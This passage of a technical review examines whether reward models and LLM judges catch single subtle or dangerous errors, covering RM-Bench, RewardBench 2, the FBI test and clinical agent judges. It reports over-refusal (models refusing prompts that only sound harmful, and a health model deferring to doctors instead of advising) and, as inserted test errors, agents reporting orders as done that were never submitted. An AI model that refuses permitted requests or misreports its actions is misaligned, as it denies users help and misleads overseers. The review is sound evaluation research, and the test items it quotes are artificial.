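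| Correct answer's style | Against concise error | Against detailed error | Against detailed error with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In Normal comparisons, both answers have the same style. In Easy ones, the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in Hard ones, the wrong answer does. Accuracy at each level is the average of its three cells, and the overall score weights the four subject areas equally.

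Suppose being correct adds c to an answer's score and a more elaborate style adds s. The model gets a Normal comparison right if c is above 0, an Easy one if c + s is above 0, and a Hard one only if c is greater than s. In the Schrödinger example, c is 0.01 and s is 0.19, so the model would pass the Normal and Easy comparisons and fail the Hard one, although correctness adds the same 0.01 in all three.

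### The 2024 results

The best model in the original study was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, with an overall average of 70.1%. Guessing would give 50%.

| Subject area | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.7 | 80.0 | 33.9 | 69.5 |
| Maths | 87.6 | 65.9 | 28.4 | 60.6 |
| Code | 75.9 | 56.9 | 30.7 | 54.5 |
| All four areas, including safety | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |

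The 46.6% that the paper's abstract gives as the average performance of leading models is one model's Hard accuracy. The same model was right 74.7% of the time when the styles matched, so the lower figure doesn't show that leading models were worse than chance at noticing subtle errors.

Without safety, that second figure, the model's Normal accuracy, falls to an average of 67.6% across chat, maths and code. Some of that accuracy could come from lucky guesses. If the model recognised the error in a share k of the pairs and guessed on the rest, its accuracy would be k + (1 − k)/2, which puts k at 60% in chat, 32% in maths and 14% in code. No model in the study did much better on code. The highest Normal accuracy there was 60.5%, from Nvidia's Nemotron-340B-Reward, which is more than 40 times the size of Skywork's model.

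Nemotron also gives separate scores for correctness and verbosity, which ought to keep an answer's length from affecting its correctness score. Liu and colleagues plotted the two scores against each other. Correct and incorrect answers formed distinct groups only in the safety pairs. In maths and code, their correctness scores overlapped heavily, so the separate score was little help in telling them apart.

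Another kind of reward model did slightly better. A language model trained by DPO can score an answer by how much more probable it makes that answer than the model it started from, known as the reference model:

score = log [ P(answer | trained model) / P(answer | reference model) ]

The study compared DPO models with ordinary reward models trained on the same preference data. The DPO models had higher Normal accuracy on all four datasets, at 60% to 64% compared with 54% to 61%. Without division by the reference model's probability, the overall averages fell to between 45% and 54%. An answer can be probable simply because its wording is common, and the division removes much of that effect.

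### Why Normal accuracy is the cleanest measure

Hard accuracy depends both on whether the model responds to the error and on whether it favours long or formatted answers. A model that favours short, plain answers can do well on it without responding to errors at all. One DPO model in the 2024 results was right on 64.7% of the Hard maths comparisons, more than twice Skywork's score, because it mostly chose the shorter or plainer answer. Its Normal accuracy in maths was 50.6%, about the same as guessing, and its Easy accuracy was 38.0%.

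Hard accuracy can also rise without any gain in Normal accuracy. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tried to remove style bias from a reward model with 9 billion parameters. They estimated how each training pair affected the model's performance at the three levels of RM-Bench, then reweighted the pairs to raise Hard accuracy and lower Easy accuracy, and retrained the model. Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points to 56.6%, Easy accuracy fell by 14.0 points, and Normal accuracy fell by 1.5 points to 69.1%. The model's preference for elaborate answers had weakened, but it was no better at telling a correct answer from a wrong one in the same style.

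The reverse can happen too. *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026) changed how a reward model combines its token vectors into a score. In the smallest model tested, Normal accuracy rose from 60.2% to 66.0% while Hard accuracy fell from 34.7% to 21.1%. Someone who looked only at Hard accuracy would conclude the change had made the model worse at finding errors.

Normal accuracy does not directly measure how a reward model responds to a one-word edit. The two responses in each maths or code pair are separate attempts at a problem, so they can differ in method, wording and layout as well as in the mistake. A reward model might choose the correct response because of one of these other differences, or miss the mistake because so much else has changed.

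The chat pairs are closer to minimal pairs, mainly in their concise form. The concise answers about Schrödinger's cat differ by a single word, while the detailed ones differ in much of their phrasing. Length also matches best in the concise answers, which average 40 tokens whether correct or not. Among the detailed answers, the wrong ones are about 16% longer (406 tokens against 351). A bias toward length therefore slightly favours the wrong answer in two of the three Normal chat comparisons, so the Normal accuracy of a model with that bias may understate how well it notices errors. Annotators checked the answers before they were rewritten, so a summary could have dropped the error it was supposed to contain.

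The chat split is also small. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) counts 129 chat items out of 1,327 in the whole benchmark. With 129 items, an accuracy of around 75% has a standard error of about 4 points, so a gap of 2 or 3 points between two models could easily be chance. *Beyond Rubrics* uses 50 of the chat items to develop its method, which leaves 79 for the test and a standard error of nearly 5 points. (Liu and colleagues give the number of chat items as 183 in one place and 129 in another. Their published chat percentages fit 183, since 79.96% is 439 out of 549 comparisons, and no whole number of comparisons gives that figure with 129 items.)

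Length and Markdown are also the only neutral changes that RM-Bench covers. Liu and colleagues noticed that one model strongly preferred code without any explanation, a bias that RM-Bench does not measure. A different benchmark, reWordBench, covers typos and paraphrases.

### Do higher scores lead to better language models?

A reward model's score on a test matters mainly if it predicts how well the model will work in use. Liu and colleagues checked this for RM-Bench with four reward models and the language models that other researchers had trained with them. The RM-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the language models' results in maths, code and safety. The p-value was 0.07, so a correlation at least this strong would turn up about 7% of the time if there were no real relationship. That is slightly above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. RewardBench, an older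 test, had a correlation of only 0.21 in the same comparison.

The evidence is thin. The correlation and p-value are consistent with a sample of just 12 points, one for each of the four models in each of the three areas, and points from the same model are not independent. The researchers also used Hard accuracy for maths and safety but Normal accuracy for code, reasoning that code answers tend to share a style. This choice makes it impossible to tell which measure is the better predictor.

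Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran a larger check in *RewardBench 2*, using each of 17 reward models both to train a language model and to pick the best of 16 drafts. Nine of the reward models came from the same family as the language model, had learned from similar prompts, and scored between 65.9% and 69.1% on RM-Bench. The language models trained with them all reached about 60 points on a set of general tasks, up from 54.1 before training. The reward model with the highest RM-Bench score, 71.2%, came from a different family, and the language model trained with it reached only 55.8. But that reward model was the second best of the 17 at picking drafts.

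RM-Bench scores may therefore be a better guide to picking drafts than to training. Both studies used general tests of ability and safety, so neither measured whether the resulting language models made fewer small, dangerous errors.

### Scores since 2024

The 2024 figures are now well out of date. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They kept the ordinary Bradley-Terry rule and changed the data, using 26 million preference pairs, up from about 80,000 in the previous Skywork collection. In the first stage, they repeatedly looked for pairs that the current reward model got wrong, found similar pairs in a large pool, and had language models label these using human-checked examples as a guide.

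The table below shows how much scores have changed. The figures for the new Skywork models come from *Open Rubric System* (2026), and the others come from *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026). RM-R1 and BR-RM are generative reward models.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (best of 2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-32B | 86.3 | 80.5 | 70.4 | 79.1 |
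| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen version (8B) | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 82.6 |
| BR-RM-Qwen-8B | 91.7 | 87.3 | 76.1 | 85.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama version (8B) | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 92.8 |

The last model had a Normal error rate of 5%, compared with 25% for the best model of 2024. Safety cannot account for much of that improvement, because even with no safety errors, the new model would need to average at least 93.3% Normal accuracy across chat, maths and code to reach 95.0% overall. The starting model also makes a large difference. The two new Skywork models in the table are the same size and were trained on the same collection, but the one built on Llama scores 9 points higher than the one built on Qwen.

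Some of the rise could come from overlap between training and test data, because RM-Bench takes its prompts from public collections and the Skywork team gathered its training pairs from more than 40 public sources. RewardBench 2 offers a partial check because about 70% of its prompts are previously unpublished human questions. In its factuality section, the reward model has to pick the one accurate answer out of four, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The best model of 2024 scored 69.9%, while the 8B Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 84.6%. If the three comparisons behind each choice were independent, 84.6% would correspond to about 95% on single pairs, since 0.95³ is roughly 0.85. The comparisons share the same accurate answer, so they aren't fully independent, but the calculation suggests that the improvement on RM-Bench is largely real.

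Progress has been uneven across subjects, at least for generative reward models. BR-RM averages 94.1% in maths, compared with 60.6% for the best model of 2024, and 77.0% in code, compared with 54.5%. In chat it averages 76.4%, compared with 69.5%, a gain not much larger than the uncertainty from so few items. A likely reason for the difference is that a model can work out the answer to a maths problem while writing its assessment, but can't work out a fact it doesn't already know, such as whether Schrödinger's cat illustrates superposition or entanglement, or what the usual dose of methotrexate is.

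Recent papers can give a misleading picture of the state of the art because their comparison tables leave out the strongest models. Miao and colleagues compare their best result, 71.1%, with 2024 reward models that score up to 70.5%. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, claim to surpass all open reward models, with 76.1% on RM-Bench. Neither table includes Skywork-Reward-V2, although its report came out in July 2025 and its best-known version scores 92.8%. The omission matters less for Miao and colleagues' main argument, which rests on comparisons between models trained on the same data.

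Reported accuracy for the same model also varies between papers. Liu and colleagues reported a Hard accuracy of 50.7% for InternLM2-20B-Reward in 2024, but *Open Rubric System* lists 62.8%. The Normal accuracies are closer, at 71.6% and 74.2%. A gap of a few points between two models is therefore hard to interpret unless the same team tested both.

### Natural and inserted errors

All of the wrong answers in RM-Bench's chat split contain errors that a model inserted on request. Mistakes chatbots make on their own may be harder to notice, and Malik and colleagues found evidence of this.

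Malik and colleagues collected two kinds of wrong answer for the factuality section of RewardBench 2. Some came from language models trying to answer the question, and others from models told to make subtle factual errors. They then built versions of the test with only natural errors, only induced errors, or a mixture. Reward models scored lowest on the version with only natural errors, and Malik and colleagues concluded that reward models are good at detecting induced errors. They did not publish the size of the difference, so it is unclear how much a test like RM-Bench overstates performance on real mistakes. The versions still ranked reward models in much the same order, with correlations above 0.85.

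The reason for the difference is uncertain. A model asked to make an error may write something that few people would believe. For example, one wrong answer in RewardBench 2 describes a "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes in Test cricket. A natural error is one that a language model produced as a likely answer, and a reward model built on a similar language model may score it highly too.

Faulty labels could also have contributed. GPT-4o first sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set of four, and the researchers discarded about 30% of the sets because the two models disagreed. If both models missed the same natural error, an inaccurate answer could have been labelled as the accurate one. A reward model that scored that answer lower because of the error would then be marked wrong.

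RM-Bench shows a similar pattern. The best model of 2024 had lower Normal accuracy on maths (65.9%) and code (56.9%), where the errors are natural, than on chat (80.0%), where they were inserted. But this is only weak support, because the subjects differ as well as the source of the errors.

### A reward based on authorship

A study from October 2026 produced much better results on minimal edits, using a reward of a very different kind. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small language model, the student, learned by trying to pass for a larger one, the teacher. The teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each of the student's answers and judged whether it had written the answer itself. It had to reply with 1 for yes or 0 for no. If ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ are the raw scores that the teacher assigned to those two replies, the probability of a yes is

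p = e^(ℓ₁) / (e^(ℓ₁) + e^(ℓ₀)) = sigmoid(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀)

and the student's reward is log p. The sigmoid is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry rule, but here it compares two possible replies about one answer, whereas Bradley-Terry compares the scores of two answers.

The teacher was a general language model with a prompt, which makes it closer to a judge model than to an ordinary reward model. It had no added scoring layer and was not trained on preference pairs for this task. In three of the four subjects, its prompt included an instruction not to judge whether the answer was better in general. Even so, the student's accuracy on new questions rose by between 5.4 and 13.0 points, so rewarding the student for sounding like the teacher partly rewarded it for being right.

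To find out how much correctness mattered, the researchers took 100 of the student's correct answers in each subject and used a fixed rule to make each one wrong with as small a change as possible. Software confirmed that each altered answer was wrong. They also made versions of both answers with a neutral label at the top, such as "Candidate response", which gave 200 comparisons per subject. The table also gives a second measure from the same study, based on the student's own mistakes. This is the share of questions where the correct attempts had the higher average reward, among those the student had answered both correctly and incorrectly during training.

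| Subject | Minimal edit | Correct version higher, minimal edits | Correct attempts higher, natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions | Change the final letter | 91.5% | 71.4% |
| School maths | Add 1 to the final number | 98.0% | 83.0% |
| Python programs | Usually change one operator or constant | 95.0% | 78.1% |
| Database queries | Usually change one part of the query | 100.0% | 89.5% |

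The reward was less reliable on natural errors in every subject, which agrees with the finding from RewardBench 2. The two columns are not perfectly comparable, because natural attempts also differ in wording and style, which could hide the effect of an error that the teacher would have detected in a minimal pair.

The minimal edits also lowered the reward substantially. On average, log p fell by 1.25 for the commonsense questions and 4.28 for the database queries, which divides the probability of a yes by about 3.5 and 72, respectively. Adding the neutral label changed log p by 0.57 to 0.78. The error had a larger effect than the neutral label in every subject, but for the commonsense questions the label still had more than half as much effect as the wrong answer.

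Several features of the test made the errors easier to find. In the maths problems, the edit changed the final number but not the working, so a derivation that arrived at 796 might end with "Answer: 797". The commonsense answers had the same flaw, with an explanation that supported one option and a final letter that named another. The researchers acknowledge that the teacher could have been reacting to the contradiction, which it could do without knowing any maths. For 31 of the 100 database queries, the usual small changes did not produce a wrong result. In 30 of these, the rule added an instruction to return no rows, which is unusual in a query, and in the other it replaced the query.

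The 91.5% to 100% range therefore shows that a strong language model can give a reward that responds sharply to a one-character error, at least when the rest of the answer provides evidence against it. In a short answer about a methotrexate dose, nothing else conflicts with "daily", so the model would need to have learned the correct schedule to detect the error.

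## Do safety benchmarks contain answers with a single harmful step?

Neither RM-Bench's safety pairs nor several newer safety datasets contain answers with a single harmful step, though the newer datasets come close. Most of them pair a refusal with an answer that complies, or change the question instead of the answer. A reward model can do very well on such pairs without checking the individual steps of a helpful answer.

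### What a 95.7% safety score measures

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model overall in the original RM-Bench study, averaged 95.7% on the safety pairs, 26 points higher than in its next-best subject area. Eighteen of the study's top 20 models scored above 85% on safety.

Liu and colleagues built the 441 safety items from two kinds of prompt. In 284 items, the prompt is harmful and the correct answer is a refusal. GPT-4o wrote these refusals, and an "uncensored" version of Llama 3.1 that complies with harmful requests wrote the wrong answers. The other 157 prompts only sound harmful, such as "How to kill an enemy in Video Game?", and the correct answer helps. GPT-4o wrote both answers to these, with instructions to be over-cautious when writing the wrong one. The instructions supplied "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" as an opening sentence for refusals.

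A reward model could get every item right by deciding only whether the prompt is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal, without checking what a helpful answer recommends. Always choosing the refusal would get only 64% of the items right, so a model that scores 95.7% must usually be able to tell a harmful prompt from one that only sounds harmful. On the harmful prompts, the model could also use differences in style between the two authors. The plain and concise rewrites may have reduced those differences, but a rewritten refusal is still easy to recognise.

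Liu and colleagues take the high safety scores as a sign that reward models are more aware of harmful content. That may be true, but these pairs can't show it, because a model that simply preferred refusals to harmful prompts would get the same scores.

### Length and refusals

The debiasing experiment by Wang and colleagues gives some idea of which cues a reward model uses on these items. They reweighted the training data in a way that tended to give more weight to pairs whose chosen answer was shorter. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench's safety items before and after debiasing.

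| Safety items | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts, before | 96.3 | 92.2 | 74.9 |
| Harmless prompts, after | 52.2 | 75.4 | 89.1 |
| Harmful prompts, before | 99.1 | 98.6 | 96.9 |
| Harmful prompts, after | 92.8 | 99.4 | 99.8 |

After retraining, accuracy on the harmless prompts fell by 44.1 points, almost to chance, in the Easy column, where the helpful answer has the more elaborate style. It rose by 14.2 points in the Hard column, where the refusal has the more elaborate style. The choice between helping and refusing is the same in all three columns, so a model that judged only whether the answer helped would score about the same in each. The original model scored 21 points higher on Easy than on Hard, and the retrained model scored 37 points lower.

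Wang and colleagues traced much of the accuracy loss to 2,112 training pairs (2.8% of the total) in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the chosen answer had more than twice as many words. Nearly all came from a part of WildGuard, a safety dataset, that contains harmless requests with suspicious wording. The pairs' weights averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 across the whole dataset. About 27% were negative, and the researchers swapped the labels on those pairs, which trained the model to prefer the refusal. When they reset all 2,112 weights to 1 and retrained, Easy accuracy on the harmless prompts was 83.0%, which recovered about 70% of the loss.

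Other pairs with the same imbalance in length but no refusal had an average weight of 0.56. By that comparison, length accounts for about 60% of the reduction in weight, and the rest is specific to refusals.

The experiment suggests that the reward model relied heavily on an answer's length and whether it refuses. It does not prove that the original model ignored everything else, because the retrained model learned errors from the swapped labels. A second version of the method, which set separate targets for each subject area, largely avoided the damage. It lowered Easy accuracy on the same items by only 1.7 points.

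### Changing the prompt instead of the answer

RM-Bench's harmless prompts come from XSTest, a 2023 test of whether language models refuse too readily. XSTest combines prompts that only sound dangerous with contrasting prompts that a model should refuse. For instance, a model should answer a question about killing an enemy in a video game but refuse the same question about a neighbour. Like a critical edit, the change is small and reverses the correct behaviour, but it is in the prompt rather than the answer, so a system can pass by classifying the prompt alone.

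Contrasting prompts are also a poor fit for reward models. Training uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't determine how scores compare across prompts. If an answer scores 2 after one prompt and 1 after another, the model could be adding 1 to the score of every answer to the first prompt. To use XSTest with reward models, Liu and colleagues had to supply two answers to each prompt, and they chose a helpful answer and a refusal.

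*From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) applies the same idea to models that read images and text together. Each example in its test set, SSU-Bench, has a safe and an unsafe combination that differ in either the image or the text. Again, the input changes and there is no answer to grade. Changing only one part of an image also proved hard, as only 14 of 60 edited image pairs were identical outside the intended area.

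### What a proper test would contain

A direct test would use a harmless question and two helpful answers, one of which contains a single unsafe step. Suppose someone asks what to do after a person has swallowed household bleach:

- "Rinse out the mouth, do not make the person vomit, and call poison control straight away."
- "Rinse out the mouth, make the person vomit, and call poison control straight away."

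The first answer is correct. Vomiting brings the bleach back up the throat, where it can burn a second time, and some may get into the lungs. The second answer is dangerous even though its other two steps are right. Deciding whether the prompt is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal is enough for RM-Bench's safety items, but it would do no better than chance here because the prompt is harmless and neither answer is a refusal.

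A reward model could still get this pair right for a bad reason, such as a general preference for answers that contain "do not". A good test would therefore include several edits to the same correct answer:

| Edit to the correct answer | Example | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a necessary warning | "make the person vomit" | Score falls |
| Add a false warning | "do not rinse out the mouth" | Score falls |
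| Reword a step (neutral edit) | "avoid making the person vomit" | Score barely changes |
| Remove the warning and add detail and formatting | The first edit in a longer answer with headings | Score stays below the correct answer's |

A model that simply favours warnings would pass the first row and fail the second. The strictest measure would be consistency across all four rows. The drop after a critical edit should also be clearly larger than any change after a neutral one.

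The same author should write both answers, and a medical expert should confirm that the edit is the only thing that makes the answer unsafe. The position of the unsafe step, early or late, and the length of the answers should vary. The test would need many pairs, because even a rare error matters when it could lead to an injury. If a reward model made no mistakes on 300 independent pairs, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%, at the 95% confidence level.

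### Datasets that come close

*SafetyPairs* (2025) has the closest design, but it uses images. It starts with an unsafe image and has an editing model change only the features that make the image unsafe under a given policy. The researchers checked more than 1,500 of these pairs by hand. Models that read images and text struggled to tell the two versions apart. Training on the pairs helped small guard models (classifiers that label content as safe or unsafe) learn from fewer examples.

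*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) takes a similar approach, using GPT-4o to rewrite unsafe answers from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, to make them safe. Some edits replaced a dangerous item with a harmless one, which is close to a single-step change. Others made the whole answer vaguer. In one failure, GPT-4o left the content unchanged and added a note at the end that the scenario was fictional. If a test included such a pair with the edited version marked as safe, it would reward models for rating harmful content as safe because of a disclaimer, so people need to check automatic edits.

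*HarmMetric Eval* (2025) tests tools that measure how harmful an answer is. Each harmful prompt has four harmful answers and three safe ones, which allows twelve comparisons between a harmful and a safe answer. The safe answers refuse, try to prevent the harm or redirect the user. None of them is a helpful answer with one dangerous step removed, so a tool can succeed by detecting whether an answer complies with the request.

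A dataset without matched pairs can also have labels that depend on the answer. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) labels each prompt and answer together. Its test set has 6,998 exchanges, of which 3.56% are harmful. When the best classifier saw only the prompts, its average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve) was 0.052, barely above the 0.036 expected from guessing, so almost all of its performance came from the answers. Other classifiers did get a useful signal from the prompt, but more than half of the exchanges they blocked on that basis were safe. These results are good evidence that the best classifier used the answer, but weaker evidence that it can detect small details, because ordinary safe and harmful answers differ in many ways at once.

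*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tests neutral edits by measuring how often paraphrasing an answer changes a guard model's verdict. Its label flip rate is the share of answers for which at least one paraphrase reverses the label. The rate depends on the number of paraphrases as well as on the guard model. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of reversing the label, ten paraphrases would give a flip rate of about 40%. A low flip rate also doesn't show that a guard model is accurate, since one that labels everything safe would have a rate of zero.

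General health benchmarks can miss harmful answers for a different reason. *MAM-AI* (2026) compares two small language models for an assistant that helps nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. On a set of questions from Kenya, the safer model gave potentially harmful answers 12.8% to 17.0% of the time, and the other did so about twice as often. HealthBench, which grades health answers against rubrics, did not reveal this difference. Its scores mostly rewarded completeness, and its penalties for bad content stayed about the same across models and prompts. With its original prompt, the safer model told the user to see a doctor in 32.7% of cases instead of giving practical advice. This partly explains why it made few mistakes, and it is another reason to test with two answers that both try to help.

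### A more closely matched test of a reward model

An experiment in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) controls the wording of its answers much better than RM-Bench's safety split does, but it measures something else. The paper studies whether language models report what a document claims when the claim is false or offensive. A response counts as faithful if it reports the claim as written, even if the claim is harmful. One document, for example, presents the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism as the conclusion of a large study.

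The researchers scored responses with the reward model from Tulu 3, an open project for training language models. They used fixed templates to write two pairs of responses for each of 940 items, one pair of summaries and one pair of answers to a question, which gave 1,880 pairs. Each pair had one faithful and one unfaithful response, and the templates kept length, tone and fluency the same within the pair. In the table, the margin is the faithful response's score minus the unfaithful one's.

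| Type of claim | Pairs | Faithful response scored higher | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective (such as politics or history) | 612 | 97.4% | 3.23 |
| Safety, all types | 772 | 78.6% | 0.78 |
| Health and safety misinformation only | 104 | 50.0% | 0.10 |
| Hard maths | 282 | 95.7% | 2.11 |
| Factual counterfactuals (false statements of fact) | 104 | 23.1% | −1.06 |

The reward model's average margin was about a quarter as large on safety content as on subjective content. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a margin of 3.23 gives the faithful response a 96% chance of being preferred, and a margin of 0.78 gives it a 69% chance. For false statements of fact, the reward model usually scored the unfaithful response higher.

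A weaker preference for faithfulness does not necessarily make a reward model less safe. When the source is wrong, a faithful response repeats the error, so a reward model that detects the error may score the other response higher. The reversal on factual counterfactuals fits this explanation. The same tendency would help when scoring answers to first-aid questions. Zahraei and colleagues limit their argument to requests to report what a source says, and say that a model should intervene when someone asks "should I drink bleach?"

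The even split on health misinformation could mean that the difference did not affect the reward model's scores, or that it affected them in opposite directions in different pairs. The published average and p-value (0.47) imply that the margins had a standard deviation of about 1.4. Many margins must have been well away from zero, so the reward model was responding to something in these pairs. The figures combine both formats, so they don't show whether it was responding to the health claim or the format.

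The researchers also tried pairs made from real model outputs. On safety content, the unfaithful responses now scored slightly higher, by 0.071 on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.49). The researchers attribute the change to quality, because the real unfaithful responses were fluent, well-organised corrections and the templated ones were cruder. They treat the templated pairs as the main result because those are better controlled, and they do not claim that the reward model prefers unfaithful responses on safety content. They also caution that the experiment measures the reward model and its training data, so it cannot show how much DPO itself contributes to the unfaithfulness they found in trained language models.

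## Do language-model judges catch a single dangerous error?

Judge models catch some kinds of single error almost every time and miss others more than half the time. GPT-4-Turbo, one of the stronger judges of 2024, missed 59% of changed numbers when it graded one answer at a time. In a November 2026 test, when openly available judges could read the patient's record, they caught nearly all wrong doses and units in clinical orders but missed about half of the misreported test results. Other judges did little better than chance when a clinical note left out an important fact.

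### The FBI test

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test called FBI. GPT-4-Turbo wrote answers to 500 prompts and then inserted 22 kinds of error into them, from a misspelled word to a wrong formula. Graduate students checked the edits. Of the 2,400 edited answers in the finished set, 1,884 contain a fault that should lower the score and 516 contain only neutral edits, such as paraphrases.

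The researchers tested five judges: GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3 70B and Prometheus 2, an open model trained to grade. On average, the judges missed more than half of the quality drops. That average includes spelling mistakes and changes of tone, which might not deserve a lower score, so the results for particular kinds of edit are more informative.

The test uses three grading methods. In single-answer grading, the judge scores the original and edited answers separately, and it misses the error if the edited answer doesn't score lower. In pairwise grading, the judge compares the two answers, and it misses the error unless it picks the original in both orders. In reference-based grading, the judge is given the original as the reference answer, and it misses the error if it gives the edited answer full marks. The table shows how GPT-4-Turbo did on the three kinds of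 edit closest to a wrong dose.

| Grading method | Changed numbers missed | Reversed facts missed | Wrong units missed | Neutral edits wrongly penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no rubric | 59% | 46% | 21% | 29% |
| One answer, with a rubric | 77% | 65% | 27% | 4% |
| Two answers, no rules | 52% | 57% | 42% | 26% |
| Two answers, with rules and a named quality to check | 40% | 27% | 48% | 28% |
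| One answer, with the original as reference | 8% | 0% | 13% | 37% |

For pairs, the last column gives the share in which the judge did not rate the two answers as equally good. Other judges did worse than GPT-4-Turbo at grading single answers. Without a rubric, Claude 3 Opus missed 89% of the changed numbers and Gemini 1.5 Pro missed 85%.

When GPT-4-Turbo graded single answers, a rubric seemed to make it slightly better at separating factual errors from neutral, harmless edits, although Doddapaneni and colleagues conclude that it graded better with simple prompts. Without a rubric, the judge lowered its score for 46% of all factual errors and 29% of neutral edits, a gap of 17 points. With a rubric, it lowered its score for 27% and 4%, a gap of 23 points. The rubric thus made the judge less likely to lower its score for either kind of change. This comparison is rough because the neutral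 edits come from all kinds of task.

The rubric's coarse scale, from 1 to 3, may also have hidden some errors. Extending it to 5 helped slightly.

In pairwise grading, GPT-4-Turbo almost never preferred an answer with a factual error. Most of its failures were ties or verdicts that depended on the order of the answers. With the plain pairwise prompt, it chose the original answer over one with a reversed fact in both orders for 39 of 91 pairs, but for 48 pairs its verdict changed when the answers were swapped. A developer who ran each comparison only once would count some of those 48 as successes.

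Reference-based grading looks far better, partly because any score below 10 counted as a detection. Of the 74 answers with a changed number, 6 scored 10 and another 21 scored 9, so more than a third still got a near-perfect grade. The judge also took marks off 37% of the neutral edits. Llama 3 70B gave full marks to only 13% of them, so its low miss rate is weak evidence that it recognised the errors. The researchers had also made the edited answers from the reference itself. In ordinary use, a correct answer would differ from the reference in much of its wording, and a single wrong number would stand out less.

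Sometimes the judge's explanation mentioned an error but the score stayed the same. For the errors GPT-4-Turbo missed in single-answer grading, the researchers used GPT-3.5-Turbo to check whether GPT-4-Turbo's explanations mentioned a mistake. When the prompt named a quality to check (for factual questions, whether the answer contained made-up content), the explanations mentioned a mistake for 23 of 59 missed reversals, 16 of 56 missed number changes and 7 of 35 missed unit errors. They did so for 31% of all missed factual errors, compared with 8% under the plain prompt.

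The judge writes its explanation before its score, but the score doesn't have to follow from it. A judge can call a wrong number a minor inaccuracy and still give the top score. The counts may be too high, because GPT-3.5-Turbo looked for any reported mistake, even if it wasn't the inserted one. Even if the counts are accurate, the explanations don't mention most of the errors that the scores missed.

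### Unsafe actions in patient records

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested judges on the work of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. The agents worked in MedAgentBench, a simulated hospital record system where they look up laboratory results and order drugs, tests and referrals. Ghafouri selected 193 runs that had passed two automatic checks, then made 416 copies with one error each and 60 copies with harmless edits, such as reordered fields.

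The six judges were all open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them: Qwen3 in two sizes (8B and 32B), gpt-oss in two sizes (20B and 120B), Gemma 3 27B, and MedGemma 27B, a version of Gemma 3 with extra medical training. Since a judge that flags everything would catch every error, the main measure subtracts false alarms on the matching correct runs:

Δ = P(flag | run with the error) − P(flag | same run without it)

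When the judges read only the task and the agent's final answer, Δ was about zero and they flagged 56% of the correct runs. About three-quarters of the errors leave the final answer unchanged, so the judges read identical text for both versions. When they also read the agent's actions and reasoning and the record system's replies, Δ reached 0.75 and false alarms fell to 6%. The table shows detection rates when the judges had all this information and were told to check each step.

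| Inserted error | Runs | Average judge | Majority of the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 98% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 93% | 100% |
| Right number, wrong unit | 60 | 99% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 95% | 100% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 95% | 95% |
| Action reported as done but never submitted | 60 | 80% | 90% |
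| Order conflicts with a laboratory result | 60 | 78% | 85% |
| Reported value contradicts the record | 60 | 49% | 35% |
| All errors | 416 | 84% | 87% |

Voting helps only when most judges are right, so the majority did worse than the average judge on misreported values, where most were wrong. Combining the judges also added little overall because they tended to miss the same errors. All six together reached a Δ of about 0.85, compared with 0.81 for the best single judges.

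Misreported values are the closest match to a wrong detail in a written answer. To catch one, the judge has to compare a number in the text with a number in the record. Without the record, Δ was close to zero because the judge had nothing to compare the number with. Adding the record's replies raised Δ by 0.64, but then adding the agent's reasoning lowered it by 0.18, possibly because the reasoning puts the wrong value in a convincing context.

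The judges generally did better on the most severe errors, those that could cause permanent harm or death. But there were only 12 of these, and nine were wrong doses, which the judges usually caught anyway. Five of the six judges caught all 12. MedGemma, the only judge with special medical training, missed four, all of them tenfold overdoses. The next level down covers errors that could cause temporary harm requiring treatment. Across these top two levels, 18 errors were each missed by a majority of judges, and all 18 were misreported values. Fixed rules set the severity levels, and no clinician reviewed them.

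False alarm rates ranged from 1% for gpt-oss 20B to 14% for gpt-oss 120B. Even a low rate matters when errors are rare. If 1% of runs contained an error, only a quarter of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct, compared with 63% if 5% of runs did. Ghafouri found that a rule-based checker could catch some of the errors the judges missed. It caught 70% of the misreported values, 30% of the unit errors and none of the wrong codes. Together, the checker and the majority vote caught 97% of the errors.

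### How a dangerous answer can earn full marks

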